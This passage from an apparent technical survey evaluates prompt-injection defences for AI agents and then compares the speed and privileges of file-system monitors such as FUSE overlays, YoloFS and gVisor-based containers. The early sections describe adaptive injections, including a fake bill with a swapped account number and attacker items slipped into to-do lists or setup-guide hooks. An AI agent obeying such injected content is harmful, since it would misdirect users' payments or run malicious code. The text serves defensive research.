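AutoDojo's attacker rewrites each injection to suit the defence and learns only how often it worked. Some defences that do well against fixed attacks fail badly against these rewritten ones. According to *AutoDojo*, a filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. One rewritten attack looked like an ordinary bill with a changed account number and had no sentence that read as an instruction.

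Against Kairos, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, which is a large improvement on 52.4% but no better than several rivals. Progent allowed 7.7% with almost the same utility. ROPE, another defence in AutoDojo's tests, allowed 4.4% and completed 59.6% of tasks. It blocks a tool call if a sensitive value in the call came from outside text instead of the user, and it has no judge for an attacker to persuade. The 8.8% is also a lower bound, because Kairos's designers assume an attacker who knows the policy and the judge, and AutoDojo's attacker does not.

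The attacks that still worked were on tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a document. If the user writes "do everything on my to-do list" and an attacker has added an item, the judge may treat that item as approved by the user. *AutoDojo* found the same weakness in undefended agents. With GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user left the choice of action to a document, and in 43.3% when the request specified everything.

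This matters for coding agents, which often get requests of the first kind. If Alice asks her agent to follow the setup guide, and the guide includes a hook, in a sense she asked for the hook. The judge would have to see what the hook does to conclude otherwise.

The models in these tests are old, and the newest GPT model among them, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025. Newer models resist these attacks better without any defence. AutoDojo's adaptive attack succeeded 8.7% of the time against an undefended GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5. Li, Wen and colleagues suspect that many newer models were trained on the standard attack text, and they acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models. Kairos would therefore have fewer successful attacks to prevent with a current agent on these benchmarks, but that is little evidence of its value against stronger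 attacks. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

### Tasks that continue past several held effects

Deferral reduced utility most when AgentDyn's tasks included an attack. In those runs, the undefended agent completed 55.5% of the user's tasks, and the agent with Kairos completed 37.1%. On AgentDojo, the agent completed more tasks under attack with Kairos than without it. Hempel and colleagues attribute part of that gain to Kairos's notices, which direct the agent back to the user's task after a refusal.

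Tasks on AgentDyn lost utility because later steps needed effects that were still being held. Tasks kept 90% of their utility when they continued past one held effect and 62% when they continued past two or more. AgentDyn's tasks average about seven steps, whereas a coding session can run to hundreds, so the loss could be much larger in real use.

Part of the problem is that each approval covers only one effect. If the judge lets the agent use a web address from an untrusted page, the address stays untrusted, and Kairos also defers the next request to that address. The judge then has to decide again, based on a longer record.

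The prototype can also keep only one scope open at a time, because Linux's overlay has a single writable upper layer. Kairos must therefore settle the open scope before it can hold another effect. If Eve's guide had called for a second doubtful write before the agent ran `git commit`, the judge would have had to decide about the hook before the hook ran.

Hempel and colleagues suggest grouping effects by the origin of their data, so that the judge would review a shorter record and one approval could cover later effects with the same origin and destination. This would need a definition of when two values share an origin, and text matching can't provide one. It would also bring back the reuse of old approvals that Saltzer and Schroeder warned against.

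## What does mediation cost, and must it run in user space?

A monitor delays every operation, including the large majority it allows. Checking the rules accounts for little of that delay. In YoloFS, which keeps its rules in the kernel, permission checks add almost no time to most operations. Zhong and colleagues measured an overhead of at most 4%, on requests for a file's attributes. Monitors outside the kernel spend far more time passing each request to user space and returning the answer.

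### Where the time goes

When a program opens a file on an ordinary file system, the processor switches into the kernel and back out again. On a FUSE file system, the same request needs at least six switches:

1. The program enters the kernel.
2. The kernel passes the request out to the FUSE program.
3. The FUSE program enters the kernel to open the real file.
4. The kernel returns the result to the FUSE program.
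5. The FUSE program enters the kernel again to deliver its reply.
6. The kernel returns to the first program.

Schubert (2024), in *Re: [PATCH RFC v2 00/19] fuse*, explained that the two programs may also run on different processor cores, which adds to the delay. Reads and writes normally require copying data between the kernel and the FUSE program as well.

An overlay slows some file operations wherever it runs. It copies a whole file the first time any part of it changes, so changing one byte of a 1 GB file takes about two seconds on a disk that reads 0.5 GB per second. YoloFS also makes this copy. Lookups get slower as layers accumulate. When Zhong and colleagues took repeated snapshots, creating new files and reading untouched ones slowed down on BranchFS and on OverlayFS, the Linux kernel's own overlay, but not on YoloFS. OverlayFS also failed at about 50 snapshots, because the list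 of layers became too long for the kernel to accept.

### What the tests measured

Hempel and colleagues timed a cycle of five operations on 4 KB files in Kairos: create, write, flush to disk, read and delete. Over three rounds of 200 cycles, the file channel added an average of 9.62 ms per cycle, or about 1.9 ms per operation. This delay includes the time requests took to leave a virtual machine as well as to pass through FUSE. The average may overstate the delay for a plain read, since flushing to disk is usually the slowest of the five operations. The network proxy added 1.15 ms per request.

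Zhong and colleagues compared YoloFS with OverlayFS and BranchFS on a server running Linux 6.8. A single thread read or wrote a staged 1 GB file in pieces of 4 KB. The table gives the speed of Ext4, the ordinary Linux file system underneath, and the change with each overlay:

| Test | Ext4 | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read in order, from disk | 0.5 GB/s | 0% | +1% | −3% |
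| Read in order, from memory | 2.5 GB/s | +1% | −23% | −62% |
| Read at random, from disk | 0.03 GB/s | −2% | 0% | −17% |
| Read at random, from memory | 2.3 GB/s | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Write in order | 0.9 GB/s | −2% | −15% | −85% |
| Write at random | 0.8 GB/s | −1% | −12% | −84% |

Going through user space slows file access only a little when the disk is slow, but a great deal when the data are already in memory. BranchFS was more than 20 times slower than the others on metadata operations, such as listing a folder or renaming a file. It added over two minutes to a build of the Linux kernel that otherwise took 20 seconds, and a bug then stopped it from finishing the rest of the test. YoloFS was about as fast as Ext4 throughout the test, except for the 3.5 seconds it took at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

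BranchFS's developers, Wang and Zheng, report much more encouraging figures. Creating a branch took 292 to 317 microseconds, whether the project had 100 files or 10,000, and committing a 1 KB change took 317 microseconds. These figures are consistent with the slow build, because an agent creates a branch once per attempt, while a build incurs the forwarding overhead on every operation.

The two groups roughly agree on reading speed. Wang and Zheng read a 50 MB file at 8,800 MB per second without BranchFS and 1,655 with it, a loss of 81%. In their write test, BranchFS was faster than the native file system, at 631 MB per second against 576, only because it ignores requests to flush data to disk until the branch commits. A power cut before then could lose data that a program had treated as saved.

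These results don't show how much of BranchFS's loss comes from running in user space. BranchFS and YoloFS differ in design as well as in where they run, and Zhong and colleagues did not build a FUSE version of YoloFS to compare. OverlayFS runs in the kernel and still lost up to 23%, so a better-designed FUSE overlay could presumably avoid some of BranchFS's loss.

### An edit and a build

Whether 1.9 ms matters depends on how many operations a job needs. If the operations run one after another, the added delay is their number multiplied by the delay for each:

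| Job | File operations | Added delay at 1.9 ms each |
|---|---|---|
| Edit one file during a chat | 10 (assumed) | 0.02 seconds |
| Large build | 100,000 (assumed) | 190 seconds |

Nobody would notice the first delay, because the model takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds to respond. The second would lengthen a 20-second build to three and a half minutes. BranchFS's measured result was close to that, but the match may be a coincidence, since Zhong and colleagues don't report how many operations their build made.

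Real builds run many jobs at once. If 16 jobs waited in parallel and the monitor could serve them all without slowing down, the 190 seconds would fall to about 12. Without that overlap, the monitor would have to handle each operation in 20 microseconds to keep the delay under 2 seconds.

Hempel and colleagues call their overhead negligible compared with the time the model takes. The claim is right for an agent that mostly reads and edits files, but much less convincing for one that rebuilds a large project after every change.

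### Making FUSE faster

One way Linux developers are reducing the overhead of user-space mediation is passthrough, which lets the kernel handle reads and writes by itself once a file is open. With passthrough, BranchFS read at 7,236 MB per second, or 82% of native speed. Linux gained passthrough in version 6.9, so Zhong and colleagues' tests on 6.8 could not have used it.

Passthrough probably would not have helped their build much, however, because a build that opens 100,000 small files still sends the FUSE program 100,000 open requests. BranchFS also uses passthrough only for unmodified files, so it doesn't speed up access to files the agent has changed. Passthrough also requires administrator-level privileges, so an ordinary user can't get the 82% while running BranchFS without root access, which BranchFS advertises as a feature.

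The other approach has the kernel and the FUSE program communicate through io_uring, a Linux interface for exchanging batches of requests through shared memory. FUSE gained support for it in Linux 6.14. According to Szeredi, in *[GIT PULL] fuse update for 6.14*, a FUSE program can deliver one reply and collect the next request in a single step, and requests can stay on the same processor core. An August 2026 update for Linux 7.3 added a way to avoid copying the data, according to Torvalds (2026), in *History log of /linux/Documentation/filesystems/fuse/uapi/fuse-uapi-io-uring.rst*. Unlike passthrough, io_uring should also help with metadata.

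How much FUSE-over-io-uring would help an agent's overlay is unknown, because there are no reported tests of it with the systems discussed here. The Linux kernel's *FUSE-over-io-uring design documentation* describes the interface as still in development, and FUSE programs have to keep the old channel open for some kinds of message.

*Toward fast, containerized, user-space filesystems* (Corbet, November 2025) still describes FUSE as having "a significant performance penalty". It also reports on patches by the developer Darrick Wong that let Ext4 run in user space, without special privileges and with good performance. If that work reaches ordinary Linux systems, speed will be a weaker reason to put a monitor in the kernel.

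### When a model or a person decides

Forwarding takes less time and money than asking a language model for a judgement. AgentBouncer, which sends unusual system calls to a language model, added 47 seconds to a programming task that took 60 seconds without it. It also added $0.0036 to the cost of the task, or $3.60 per thousand such tasks. Most users will care more about the added time.

Joos and Pradel report that the model took 3.3 seconds per decision and made 7.8 decisions per task, which accounts for about 26 of the 47 seconds. If forwarding the task's 28,167 requests caused all the remaining delay, each request took about 0.8 ms. This estimate is rough because an agent doesn't take exactly the same steps in every run.

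Without stored decisions and preset permissions, one task would have taken the model 25.5 hours and cost about $13. AgentSentinel averaged 63.7 model calls per task and added 4.5 times as much time and 9.6 times as much cost as AgentBouncer.

Kairos increased token use (tokens are the units of text that model providers charge for) by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack. Hempel and colleagues attribute the entire increase to the judge. By comparison, CaMeL's developers report that it needs about 2.8 times the input tokens of an ordinary agent.

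Human decisions take even longer. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took 23.4 seconds when the prompt gave the exact details of an action. Kairos could forward about 12,000 file operations in that time. Avoiding one unnecessary prompt can therefore save more time than a faster file system would, at least for a user waiting at the screen.

### Three alternatives to a FUSE overlay

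A monitor could instead be part of the kernel, as YoloFS is. It could intercept system calls, as AgentBouncer does. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) describe another such system, which they built after BranchFS. Or it could replace the kernel that the agent deals with, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *TimeTravelContainer*.

| Design | Speed | Privileges needed | Runs on | Code to trust, besides the host's kernel |
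|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUSE overlay (BranchFS) | Slow for builds | None, without passthrough | Linux | About 3,400 lines |
| Kernel file system (YoloFS) | Close to Ext4 | Administrator, to install it | Linux 6.8 and 7.0 | 2,700 lines in the kernel, 8,000 outside |
| System-call interception (Sandlock) | Native for fixed rules, unmeasured for staged files | None | Linux 6.12 or later | About 7,000 lines |
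| User-space kernel (TimeTravelContainer) | Fast to clone, unmeasured for file operations | None | Linux, Mac, Windows | A substitute for much of the Linux kernel |

The line counts are not a ranking, because the programs do different things. BranchFS is the shortest partly because it has no access rules.

**A kernel file system** is the fastest option with published file measurements. Its main drawback is that a mistake in its code can crash or expose the whole machine, whereas a mistake in a FUSE program is confined to one process. It can also be hard to install. Guo and colleagues point out that adding a kernel module to a shared computing cluster or a personal laptop is either complex and insecure or may need weeks of IT approval, if it is allowed at all. YoloFS's developers also have to adapt it to new kernel versions because the kernel's internal interfaces change.

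**System-call interception** needs no kernel module. Sandlock saves time by having the kernel enforce fixed rules, such as which folders the agent may read, through Landlock and a seccomp filter. Only decisions that depend on what happens during the run go to a supervisor in user space.

Overhead was very low for the first group. Sandlock took about 5 ms to start, and the database Redis handled 75,200 write requests per second inside it, compared with 75,500 outside. But Redis works mostly in memory, so this test is weak evidence about file access. For the second group, Wang and Zheng measured only network messages. The round-trip time between two sandboxed programs rose from 20 to 55 microseconds.

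When it stages files, Sandlock goes back to relying on user space, much as FUSE does. By default, its supervisor intercepts the file calls and redirects writes to an upper layer, so each call requires a trip to user space. Sandlock also offers BranchFS as an alternative. Wang and Zheng report no file benchmark for either option.

With interception, a program can also try to change a request after the supervisor has checked it. Sandlock therefore freezes every process that could alter the command line of a program about to start before it examines that command line. If it can't freeze them, it refuses the request. A FUSE program doesn't have this problem with file requests because it works from the kernel's copy.

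TimeTravelContainer is based on gVisor, a **user-space kernel** from Google. gVisor handles an application's system calls itself, so the agent's programs never deal directly with the host's kernel for their files. This makes it a natural place to check every file operation without FUSE. TimeTravelContainer also runs on more systems than the others. It needs no hardware virtualization on Linux, uses Apple's built-in virtualization support on recent Macs, and runs through the Linux subsystem, WSL 2, on Windows.

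TimeTravelContainer can also copy the whole environment, including running programs and their memory. The overlays restore only files, so if an agent undoes a change while a database server is running, the server may still hold the undone change in memory. Guo and colleagues tested this on chip-design software that takes a long time to load. Saving a session and reopening it took 86.5 seconds, while cloning the live session took 1.03 seconds. With six copies of the session running, TimeTravelContainer also used 56% less memory, even after the copies had diverged.

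That comparison is with restarting the software, not with running it outside the container, so it doesn't measure the overhead of ordinary file operations. Wang and Zheng say that gVisor slows down system calls and causes compatibility problems for build tools, but they give no measurements of either. gVisor also requires far more trusted code than a FUSE program because it has to imitate Linux's handling of processes, memory, files and networks, although doing so shields the host's kernel from the agent. TimeTravelContainer doesn't include a policy on which files an agent may use, so someone would have to add one.

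### Dividing the work

Only the monitor's decisions that need a person or a language model have to be made in user space, and these are rare. AgentBouncer's preset permissions settled nearly all of its requests, but every request still had to leave the kernel to be checked against them. If the kernel could apply the same permissions, only about 930 of the 28,167 requests per task would have to leave it.

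A seccomp filter can't do this for files, because it can't read the path in a request. A kernel file system can, and YoloFS already does. A kernel file system seems best for someone who controls their own Linux machine and runs large builds. On a machine where nobody may install kernel code, a FUSE overlay is still a reasonable choice for editing and small projects. The user could also keep build output, which is easy to regenerate, in a folder outside the overlay, as long as the sandbox blocks the agent from everything else outside it.
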